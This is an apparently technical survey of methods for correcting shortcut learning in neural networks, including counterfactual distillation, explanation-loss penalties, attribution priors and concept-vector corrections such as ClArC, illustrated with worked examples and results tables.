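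The plant study suggests that an expert can save effort by making one correction that applies to every image. The biologist could do this with a single judgment about backgrounds because the wrong evidence was always in the same kind of place. The overview also describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows users the words it associates with work or personal messages and lets them change the words' weights. In a user study, this helped people understand the system and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

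### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and colleagues built a correction method, called counterfactual knowledge distillation, on an expert's judgements of counterfactuals. The watermarked smile data show how it works:

1. Train an image generator on the same pictures as the classifier.
2. For each picture, generate a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to the other class. For a face that isn't smiling, it might have a smile or a bolder watermark.
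3. Ask a teacher, ideally a domain expert, whether the true class has changed.
4. If the face still isn't smiling, the counterfactual is "false". Add it to the training data with the original label, "not smiling".
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.
6. Generate counterfactuals for the validation pictures and compute the feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. Repeat the process if necessary, and keep the version with the highest feedback accuracy.

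The shortcut inflates ordinary validation accuracy but not feedback accuracy. If the classifier relies on the watermark, many counterfactuals will change only the watermark, and the teacher will reject them. As the classifier learns to rely on the mouth, more counterfactuals will show a real change of expression.

False counterfactuals are useful because they tend to belong to groups missing from the training data. Suppose the data contain 500 unsmiling faces, all with a faint watermark, and 500 smiling faces, all with a bold one, so both minority groups are empty. The generator was trained on both expressions and both watermarks, but never in the missing combinations. If it makes one counterfactual per picture and changes only the watermark, it adds 500 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark and 500 smiling faces with a faint one. All four groups then have 500 members, and the watermark no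 longer predicts the label. Methods that give more weight to minority examples can't do this, because there are none in the data. Delzer and Bender discard the true counterfactuals, since these usually belong to groups that are already large.

The method takes a lot of human work and computation. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 pictures, so a human teacher would have had to make 4,000 judgements. At an assumed three seconds each, that is more than three hours of work for a single round. They instead used an oracle, a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut, which a practitioner would not normally have. Even with only one round, the method was the most computationally demanding of those they tested. The workload also grows with the number of classes, since with ten classes each picture could be changed towards nine others.

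A weak generator can make the correction process useless. Bender and colleagues tried four generators on a cancer detection task in which the colour of the tissue images revealed the hospital. The uncorrected classifier had an average group accuracy of 55.3%. After correction, its accuracy was between 48.4% and 55.3% with three of the generators, and only the fourth improved it, to 78.7%. They also tested a human teacher, who improved a classifier, but only on a synthetic task about the brightness of squares.

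### Removing the artefact from the data

Another way to break the link between a confounder and a label is to delete the confounder from the training images. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, do this with a dictionary of picture elements. They write each image as

$$x = d_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j d_j ,$$

where the $d_j$ are elements such as short pen strokes, most of the coefficients $\alpha_j$ are zero, and $d_0$ is a small remainder. They then compute an attribution for each element instead of each pixel. Unlike the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, these elements are pieces of the picture itself, so removing one from the image just means subtracting $\alpha_j d_j$.

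Schnake and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with three kinds of watermark: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varied, and a small signature. Every 6 in the training set had the watermark. They ranked the elements by how much their attributions overlapped with the watermark, subtracted the top-ranked ones from the training images, and trained a new network. In the test images, the watermark was spread evenly over all ten digits. At best, the new networks were less accurate than networks trained on clean data by 0.7 percentage points for the stripe, 0.0 for the dotted line and 0.2 for the signature. For the stripe and the dotted line, removing square patches or elements from two standard mathematical transforms did no better than leaving the watermark in place.

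A cleaned dataset protects every model later trained on it, whereas counterfactuals target the faults of one classifier. However, these results come from simple images, and the researchers used an exact mask of the watermark in place of a person's judgement. They also found the best number of elements to remove by measuring accuracy on test data without the shortcut, and practitioners may not have such data. The method suits confounders that lie on top of the picture, such as watermarks. It is hard to see how anyone could subtract "male" from a portrait to correct the hair-colour classifier, but a counterfactual generator can redraw the face.

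### When the expert is wrong

All these methods assume that the feedback is right, and the experiments rarely test what happens when it isn't. Teso and Kersting simulated corrections that were always accurate and complete. They suggested giving counterexamples less weight when the feedback is unreliable, but did not test this. The overview argues that mistakes in explanations could do more harm than mistakes in labels because explanations convey more information.

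The experiment with coloured pixels shows how much influence an expert can have. Both rules fitted all the data, and the corrections alone determined which rule the better-suited classifier moved towards. If the expert had favoured the wrong rule, accuracy on similar data would not have revealed the mistake.

Bender and colleagues tested the extreme case of a teacher who accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. A random teacher accepts some pictures whose true class has changed but whose label has not, so the classifier learns from wrong labels. The result confirms that the gains from real teachers came from their knowledge, but the test did not measure how much harm an expert who is wrong one time in ten would do.

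Even correct feedback can fail to help. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, analysed how counterexamples affect random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Counterexamples made the model's decision boundary more likely to move, but not always in a useful direction. In simulations, a filter that made no counterexamples from outliers could separate helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones. Slany also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which a user's corrections carry too little weight relative to the rest of the data to affect the model's predictions.

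An expert can reduce the risk by ruling out only what is certainly irrelevant. Schramowski and colleagues prefer this to having experts mark the right evidence, because scientists often don't know what that evidence is. In the plant study, no one could have outlined the signs of disease on an infected leaf that looked healthy. The biologist excluded only the background, and the corrected network could still classify samples without visible symptoms. It did so mainly by using wavelengths that an ordinary colour image does not record.

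## Penalising wrong explanations during training

In the plant study, the biologist's masks changed the network without adding any training examples. Schramowski and colleagues put them into an explanation loss, a term in the training objective that grows when the model's attributions disagree with the expert. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, give the general form of such an objective:

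$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{attr}_\theta(X), M\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $X$ for the inputs, $y$ for the labels and $M$ for the expert's feedback, while $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises a wrong explanation relative to a wrong prediction. Unlike counterexamples, this method doesn't require anyone to decide what should replace a copyright tag, and it doesn't enlarge the training set. But training uses gradients, so the attribution must be differentiable.

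### The loss term by term

The loss that Ross and colleagues proposed adds up a task loss, an explanation loss and weight decay:

$$-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The task loss is cross-entropy, where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$. Weight decay penalises large weights. In the explanation loss, the expert mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marks part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked parts add nothing to the loss. For each marked part, the loss sums the log probabilities over all classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to the part, and squares it.

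Take the horse and the copyright tag again. A logistic model sees the shape $s$ and the tag $t$, and gives "horse" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w_s s + w_t t)})$. With two classes, the summed log probabilities are $\log p + \log(1-p)$. Their derivative with respect to the score $w_s s + w_t t$ is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, and the score changes by $w_t$ for each unit of $t$. If the expert marks the tag as irrelevant, the penalty is therefore

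$$\big((1-2p)\,w_t\big)^2 .$$

Compare a model that relies equally on shape and tag with one that uses only the shape:

| | Weights (2, 2) | Weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "horse" for a tagged horse (1, 1) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Task loss on the tagged horse | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Sum of squared weights | 8 | 16 |
| Penalty on the tag | 3.72 | 0 |
| Probability of "horse" for an untagged horse (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.982 |

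The task loss is the same for both models, but the weight decay term is lower for the one that uses the tag. With $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, the value that Ross and colleagues used, the difference is only 0.0008, so any $\lambda_1$ above about 0.0002 gives the other model the lower total loss.

If the loss in this example used only the log probability of "horse" instead of the sum over classes, the gradient would be $(1-p)w_t = 0.036$, and its square would be close to zero whenever the model was confident. In practice, however, Ross and colleagues found the sum only slightly more stable than the log probability of the predicted class.

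The penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$, however large $w_t$ is. For the untagged horse, the model with weights (2, 2) outputs 0.5, so it gets no penalty on the picture where the tag misleads it. A network can also lower the penalty by becoming less confident about everything. This fits Ross and colleagues' finding that when $\lambda_1$ was too large, the task loss became negligible and accuracy fell to chance.

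They considered the opposite approach of requiring large gradients where the evidence should be, but rejected it because a relevant feature's gradient should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked parts, since an expert's mask may be imprecise.

### The original experiments

On the digits with a grey square in the corner, masks over the squares raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level of a network trained on clean digits. In a second experiment, on tabular data, Ross and colleagues joined 30 measurements of breast tumours to four measurements of iris flowers, so that the flower species gave away the tumour's class. The network was 92% accurate on average over 350 random splits of the data, but 81% on test data without the flower measurements. After training with the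 flower columns masked, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

They also devised the grids of coloured pixels that Teso and Kersting later used, in which two rules fit every image. With ordinary training, the network always learned the rule about the corners. Penalising the corners made it switch to the rule about the top row, although over a wide range of $\lambda_1$ it used a mixture of both. With everything except the corners masked, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy when the training set was small, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

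When no expert mask exists, the same loss can be used to train several models for an expert to choose from. Ross and colleagues train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as "irrelevant", train another model with that mask, and repeat. On the digits, one repetition recovered the clean accuracy, though the last models partly relied on the grey squares again. An expert still has to pick the model with the best reasons, because several models may be equally accurate on data like the training data.

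### Setting the weight and collecting masks

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data. If those data contain the same confounder, this favours a penalty that is too weak. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the task loss and the explanation loss are about equally large. In their test, setting $\lambda_1$ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments, but the right value depends on the scale of the gradients and doesn't carry over to other problems.

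Only some training examples need a mask. On the coloured grids, the switch between rules took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the data. It took only 50 when every batch included some masked examples, which is easy to arrange. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) likewise found that a few dozen masks were enough for this loss on digits with a misleading square, while counterexamples required considerably more.

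### Penalising groups of features

The input gradient of a single pixel is a poor way to control a model's use of a feature such as colour or shape, which many pixels share. Penalising it also takes extra time and memory. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, so if the loss contains a gradient, the computer has to differentiate a derivative. In a timing test by Rieger and colleagues, the penalty of Ross and colleagues raised the time for one pass through the digits from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds and the peak memory from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes.

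Rieger and colleagues replace the gradient with contextual decomposition. For a chosen group of features, this method splits the output of every layer into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a remainder $\gamma$. If a layer computes $3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the group is $x_1$ alone, then $\beta = 3x_1$ and $\gamma = 2x_2$. The method passes both parts to the next layer and splits that layer's output the same way, until the class scores are also a sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between the group's final $\beta$, rescaled to behave like a probability, and a target that the user sets. The target is zero for a group that should not matter.

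Rieger and colleagues tested their penalty on coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training set, and the test set inverted the colours. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned only colour. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels, which left the network free to use combinations of them. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 0.2% using the loss of Ross and colleagues, but the network still misclassified most digits. The next section covers penalising a concept's direction inside the network, an alternative for features like colour.

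Their medical experiment used a public collection of skin photographs in which about half of the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, appear next to a coloured patch. A program, not an expert, made the masks by dividing each picture into segments and flagging those whose colour differed clearly from typical Caucasian skin. The results below are for test images without patches.

| Training | AUROC | F1 |
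|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, after deleting all images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Discarding the affected images gave most of the improvement without using any explanations. This only works if enough images remain, and here half of the benign class did. The gradient penalty's poor result may be weak evidence about the method, since memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it with small batches and hardly any tuning. Penalising one shortcut also leaves others in place. They noticed that the corrected network, like the ordinary one, used rulers, which doctors place next to cancerous lesions more often than next to benign ones.

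A feature's target importance doesn't have to be zero. On records of criminal defendants, Rieger and colleagues trained a network that predicts reoffending to give more importance to race and its interactions with other features. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to reoffend fell from 47% to 39%, and among white defendants it fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network gave 44% and 23%, respectively. The fall for Black defendants is only two or three times the variation between runs, and the fall for white defendants is within that variation. Still, the result suggests that ignoring a sensitive feature is not always the right correction.

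Friedrich and colleagues later tested contextual decomposition with masks that marked arbitrary regions. On digits with a misleading square, correct masks improved test accuracy by 18.2 percentage points and arbitrary masks by 17.8, so almost none of the gain in that experiment depended on the expert's knowledge. The loss of Ross and colleagues improved accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones. This control is worth running whenever a study reports a gain from an explanation loss.

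### Penalising patterns of attribution

Sometimes an expert can't mark any input as irrelevant but knows how the attributions should relate to one another. Genes that work together, for example, should have similar importance. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turn such knowledge into a penalty that they call an attribution prior. Their prior for genes is

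$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s attribution over the dataset and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the known link between genes $i$ and $j$. Two further priors encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, and a few features to carry most of the total.

They wanted to apply these priors to integrated gradients, which don't go flat as the plain gradient does but take too long to compute at every training step. Their solution, expected gradients, draws the baseline $x'$ at random from the training data and the position $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1, and averages

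$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

over the draws. For the function $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, with the baseline at 0, a draw gives 2 if $\alpha$ is below ½ and 0 if it is above. Either value alone is a bad attribution, but their average is 1, the same as for integrated gradients. Over a whole training run the errors average out, so one draw per input at each step was enough in the image experiments. Since the baselines are real data, black pixels no longer score zero automatically.

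Erion and colleagues tested the gene prior on leukaemia, predicting how well 145 drugs would kill cells from 218 patients. On patients kept out of training, the network with the prior predicted drug response significantly better than the same network without it (p = 0.002 over ten training runs each). The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the links between genes, so the biological knowledge did matter here. Applying the same prior to plain input gradients didn't significantly improve on the network without a prior, which supports their choice of attribution method.

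On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, smoothing the attributions of pixels lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%, but made the network more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy images. A weaker penalty kept accuracy at 92.5% but gave only modest protection against noise. The assumption that neighbours should have similar attributions suits pixels less well than linked genes, because it is wrong wherever two objects meet in an image.

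Researchers also disagree about how much time and memory these methods need. Rieger and colleagues described expected gradients as too slow and memory-hungry to run on the skin photographs. Erion and colleagues reran that experiment and found that expected gradients ran faster than contextual decomposition and used less memory. They attribute the discrepancy to Rieger and colleagues having frozen the network's early layers and computed their outputs in advance. The two accounts are compatible, because contextual decomposition takes little computation when the penalty concerns a few groups of features and only the last layers are being trained, but a lot when every feature needs its own attribution. It also needs a splitting rule for each type of layer, while expected gradients work on any network with gradients.

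### Prescribing the shape of a response

An expert may also know which way a feature should move the output, as a doctor does for asthma in the pneumonia case. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, constrain this kind of relationship. The partial dependence of a model on a feature $x_k$ is the average output when $x_k$ takes a given value and all other features keep the values they have in the data:

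$$\text{PD}(x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f\big(x_k, x_{-k}^{(i)}\big) .$$

A model's partial dependence on the age of concrete at 28 days, for instance, is the average strength it predicts when every sample's age is set to 28 days and the ingredients are unchanged. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. The explanation loss is the mean squared distance between that curve and a curve of the shape the expert expects, which for concrete is $\phi_0\ln(\text{age}) + \phi_1$. The expert supplies only the logarithmic shape, and training alternates between fitting the network and refitting $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$.

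The choice of ages at which to compare the curves mattered most. Claes and colleagues trained networks on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on 706 older samples. Constraining the curve only at ages in the training data helped somewhat with the largest training set, but with smaller ones it either didn't help or made the predictions worse. Networks constrained at evenly spaced ages across the full range predicted almost as well as if the training data had included old concrete. The result was similar for the acidity of lakes and rivers, where the known curve was a logarithm of alkalinity. Expert knowledge is most useful where there are no data, and a penalty evaluated only on the training examples can't apply it there.

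When the training data covered the whole range, the benefit was largest for small training sets, and on concrete it had disappeared by 100 samples. A roughly correct curve still helped in a test with misspecified knowledge. However, using the method against a shortcut raises two difficulties. First, Claes and colleagues tested it on regression problems without confounders and fit the free parameters to the data. In the pneumonia records, a free slope for asthma would have the wrong sign, so the doctor would have to fix the sign as well as the shape. Second, a partial dependence is an average, so if a feature raises the output for half of the cases and lowers it equally for the other half, the curve is flat and the loss does not detect the feature's effect.

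### Coarse boxes, and rewarding the right evidence

Outlining an object pixel by pixel takes far longer than drawing a box around it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether boxes are good enough, using PASCAL VOC and the larger benchmark MS COCO. A box includes some background, so the result depends on what the loss demands inside it. They compared four losses:

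| Loss | Attributions inside the box | Attributions outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues, for any attribution method | Unconstrained | Pushed towards zero |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Every pixel pushed up | Unconstrained |
| L1 | Every pixel pushed up | Pushed towards zero |
| Energy | Total share pushed up | Total share pushed down |

The energy loss is minus the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. If the positive attributions add up to 6 inside and 2 outside, the share is 0.75. The network can raise this share by concentrating on any part of the box, so the loss doesn't require it to use the background inside the box around a bird. This loss gave the best balance between the share and classification performance. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, its results hardly changed, while those of the L1 loss became markedly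 worse.

Boxes on 25 images, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training data, raised the share by up to 23 percentage points and lowered the F1 score by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the training images did about as well as boxes on all of them. Constraining attributions at a middle layer instead of at the pixels made training 1.7 times as fast, with similar gains.

In general, though, the more a network concentrated on the objects, the less accurately it classified. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so a person in the picture is still good evidence for a bicycle. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100 to test whether the loss helps when the context changes. In its training images, every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water, while in the test images the backgrounds are mixed. With boxes on 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised overall accuracy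 from 68.7% to 71.2%. Accuracy on the worst group, water birds on land, rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

They then reversed the task, training the network to classify the background and treating the area outside the boxes as the right evidence. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same pictures and boxes can therefore help train a network to rely on either the bird or the background.

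Rewarding the right evidence without penalising the wrong evidence may not be enough. Rao and colleagues found that per-pixel cross-entropy, which works this way, had only a minor effect on the attributions they displayed. Friedrich and colleagues tested another reward method, HINT, on clothing pictures with a misleading square. Test accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.3% without any correction and 89.4% with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. A network can attend to the shirt and still use the square. Poor tuning may partly explain the failure, because HINT gained 21 points on the same pictures when its masks were incomplete, and 17.7 points on digits with correct masks. Penalising attributions to the confounder is safer when it is known. When it isn't, boxes around the object are more useful, provided that the loss also discourages attributions outside them. With either approach, a network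 may satisfy the loss without changing the evidence it uses, as a later section discusses.

### Penalising the regions that suffice for a prediction

All the image losses above act on the whole heatmap, including faint attributions that may have no effect on the decision. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, instead search for a small set of regions that is enough to produce the prediction, and penalise only the members of that set that lie outside the expert mask. They divide an image into 50 regions. For a set of regions $S$, they measure

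$$F(S) = p(y \mid \text{only } S \text{ visible}) + 1 - p(y \mid S \text{ hidden}),$$

which is high if $S$ alone supports the correct class $y$ and the rest of the image does not. A greedy search adds one region at a time, always choosing the one that raises $F$ most. This gives a ranking $v_1, v_2, \dots$

The deviation loss applies if the top region lies outside the mask, and equals $F(\{v_1\})$. The redundancy loss goes through the remaining regions and charges each one outside the mask for what it added:

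$$\sum_{r=2}^{k} \max\big(0,\; F(S_r) - F(S_{r-1})\big)\,\mathbf{1}[v_r \text{ outside the mask}],$$

where $S_r$ contains the top $r$ regions. Suppose that the top region for a picture of a dog is a patch of grass with $F = 0.9$. Adding the dog's head raises $F$ to 1.3, and adding another patch of grass raises it to 1.4. The deviation loss is 0.9 and the redundancy loss is 0.1, because the head is free. Chen and colleagues give both losses a weight of 0.5.

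The search runs the model many times on partly hidden images. To limit this computation, the method applies the losses only at every tenth training step, and only to images that the model classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. Training still took 1.8 to 10.9 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

The masks contain new information, so they could improve accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning even if the attributions did not help. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two controls with the same masks but no attribution loss. One replaces the background with a uniform colour in some training images. The other, Mixed-Rand, pastes the object onto the background of a different image. The table gives mean accuracy (%) over three runs for three types of network on two benchmarks with object masks.

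| Benchmark and network | Fine-tuning | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Background removed | Mixed-Rand | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
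| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

The subset-based losses have the best average, but one of the controls does best in three of the six rows. The largest gain, almost 15 points for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, can't be credited to this particular loss, because every method with masks achieved it. On ImageNet-S with a ViT, the subset-based losses beat the controls because editing the backgrounds lowered accuracy, and their gain over fine-tuning is about as large as the variation between runs. The clearest evidence for the method comes from ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S. On average, editing the backgrounds also beat the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and it needs no attributions or second derivatives, so it is a sensible first choice for a practitioner who has object masks. However, none of these tests changes the backgrounds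 of the test images, so they measure accuracy on familiar data and can't show whether the model still relies on a shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also applied their losses to AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that takes an image of a phone's screen, writes a short line of reasoning and then gives the coordinates of a click. The expert mask is a box around the correct button or icon. Since the output is a sequence of words and numbers, $F$ adds up the probabilities of all its tokens, and the search stops after two screen regions. They collected 936 single-click tasks and trained the model once with each method.

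| Training | Clicks inside the target | Top evidence overlaps the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Screen outside the box masked or blurred in some examples | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Subset-based losses | 89.2% | 86.2% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a test set of 65 tasks. The agent would then have clicked correctly on 55, 56, 57 and 58 of them under the four methods. These one-task differences can't establish a ranking because each method was run only once, and Chen and colleagues call the study preliminary. The agent clicked more accurately after reinforcement learning than after ordinary fine-tuning, but its attributed evidence overlapped less with the target.

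## Removing an unwanted concept from inside a trained model

A mask can't separate a colour cast from the lesion or bone beneath it, so it would have to cover the whole image. The penalty would then discourage the network from using any of the image. But the confounder may have its own direction in the network's activations, in which case a correction can use a concept vector to target that direction.

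In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on a network that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. They brightened some training X-rays from one age group, so that brightness became a shortcut. The network was 78.8% accurate on normal X-rays and 49.8% accurate when every X-ray was brightened. The penalty of Ross and colleagues, with a mask over the whole image, left accuracy on the brightened X-rays at 49.8%. Penalising the network's sensitivity to a concept vector for brightness raised it to 77.7%.

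A concept vector also requires less annotation than masks, since each image needs only a label for whether the confounder is present. If SpRAy has already clustered the heatmaps, the clusters can supply these labels.

### Estimating the direction

A concept vector is usually the weight vector of a linear classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that these weights can point in the wrong direction, because a classifier also uses anything that helps cancel noise.

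Suppose a layer has two neurons. A watermark adds 1 to the first neuron's activation and nothing to the second's, so its true direction is (1, 0). Both neurons also respond equally to the picture's contrast.

| | Low contrast | High contrast |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Watermark | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |

The first neuron alone can't separate the two rows, since its values are 0 and 2 without the watermark and 1 and 3 with it. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives 0 without the watermark and 1 with it. A classifier therefore learns weights proportional to (1, −1), even though the watermark has no effect on the second neuron.

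Pahde and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations $a_n$ and the confounder labels $t_n$:

$$v \;\propto\; \sum_n (a_n - \bar a)(t_n - \bar t)$$

With yes-or-no labels, this vector points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. In the example, the averages are (1, 1) and (2, 1), and their difference is (1, 0), the true direction. Contrast doesn't affect the difference because its average is the same in both rows. The covariance treats each neuron separately, so it never uses one neuron to cancel the noise in another.

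Classifier weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If the first neuron's outputs were 1,000 times larger, the classifier would need weights proportional to (0.001, −1), which point almost entirely along the second neuron, which is the wrong one. The covariance vector would still point along the first neuron.

To measure the error in real networks, Dreyer and colleagues added a confounder to images and compared the resulting change in activations with each vector. In one network, covariance vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change (1 means the same direction), while vectors from classifiers and other regressions were below 0.6. Yet Pahde and colleagues found that the classifier vectors were better at separating images with and without the concept, so good separation doesn't prove that a vector points in the right direction. A sensible heatmap doesn't prove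 it either, because heatmaps for all types of vector highlighted an inserted timestamp about equally well.

Computing the vector from pairs of images that differ only in the confounder helps, when such pairs can be made. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) made them by pasting light reflections onto skin photographs. The covariance vector's average similarity to the change in single images was 0.62 with these pairs and 0.47 with ordinary photographs. For classifier vectors, the figures were 0.34 and 0.33.

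Covariance cancels only what is unrelated to the label. If a second concept tends to appear with the confounder, the difference of averages includes part of that concept too. This can happen even when all the images come from one class.

### Projecting the concept out

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of corrections that use a concept vector. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced its simplest member, projective ClArC, which inserts one extra step after the chosen layer:

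$$h(a) = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\, v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the confounder. The step measures how far an activation lies from $z$ along $v$ and subtracts that distance. Afterwards every image has the same amount of the concept, and the activation's components perpendicular to $v$ are unchanged. The method often needs no retraining, because the network usually already classifies images without the confounder correctly.

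Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures the shape of a horse and the second measures a copyright tag. A tagged picture has the activation (3, 2), and the clean reference is (2.9, 0.2), so the difference is (0.1, 1.8).

- With the concept direction (0, 1), the distance along $v$ is 1.8. Subtracting (0, 1.8) gives (3, 0.2). The tag falls to its clean level and the shape survives.
- With the entangled direction (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 0.06 + 1.44 = 1.5. Subtracting (0.9, 1.2) gives (2.1, 0.8). The shape has lost almost a third of its value, and part of the tag remains.

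The entangled direction could arise if the tagged pictures used to compute the vector also showed horses more clearly. Correcting along this direction also damages untagged pictures. For example, a picture with little horse shape and no tag might lie at (1, 0.2). The correct direction leaves it unchanged, while the entangled one moves it to about (1.7, 1.1), adding evidence of both a horse and a tag.

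Projection therefore works well only if clean images hardly vary along $v$, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. Bareeva and colleagues found that this assumption failed for reflections on skin. Clean photographs varied considerably along $v$, and those with pale skin or white patches had high values. Such patches may matter for the diagnosis, so removing $v$ could remove useful evidence.

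The choice of layer affects how well the vector isolates a concept. In experiments on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, Anders and colleagues found that a simple jigsaw pattern was easiest to unlearn at the input. A mannequin's head, which the network had associated with stoles, was easiest to unlearn at the deepest layer they tested. Delzer and Bender warn that finding a good layer may take extensive tuning.

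### Adding the concept everywhere

Augmentative ClArC instead adds the confounder to images that lack it. It uses the same formula, but $z$ is the average activation of images that have the confounder. If the average tag value among tagged pictures is 2, an untagged picture at (2.9, 0.2) moves to (2.9, 2). Once the tag value is the same for every class, it can't help predict the label.

At first, the network still uses a tag value of 2 as evidence for "horse", so the layers after the correction need fine-tuning. Delzer and Bender explain that the earlier layers must stay frozen because training them could move the concept to a different direction, which the old vector would miss. Fine-tuning after a projection also requires freezing the earlier layers.

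Anders and colleagues applied this correction at random to half the activations during fine-tuning. They then added the concept vector to every validation image's activations. The corrected networks were far more accurate than networks given ordinary fine-tuning, and at the best layer they lost almost no accuracy. But the test used the same vector as the training, so it shows only that the network ignores the vector. If the vector had missed the concept, the result would have looked just as good. This may have happened with a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, where heatmaps showed the corrected network still used part of it.

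### Penalising sensitivity to the concept

Right Reason ClArC, the method that Dreyer and colleagues used on the brightened X-rays, adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

This resembles the loss of Ross and colleagues, except that it penalises the score's sensitivity to a direction inside the network instead of to a pixel. If the score is 2 × shape + 1.5 × tag, its gradient is (2, 1.5). With $v$ = (0, 1), the penalty is 1.5² = 2.25, and it reaches zero only when the tag's weight does. If $v$ is instead the entangled direction (0.6, 0.8), weights of (2, −1.5) also give a penalty of zero, because 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0. The tag would then count as evidence against a horse, and the penalty would not correct this. A penalty therefore needs an accurate vector as much as a projection does.

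Unlike the other two corrections, the penalty can apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues made a timestamp a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but features that resemble a timestamp are legitimate evidence for "digital clock". Projecting out the timestamp or adding it everywhere lowered accuracy on the clock and similar classes, while applying the penalty only to the "tench" score did not. The penalty lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for input gradients, because it only requires computing gradients back to the chosen layer.

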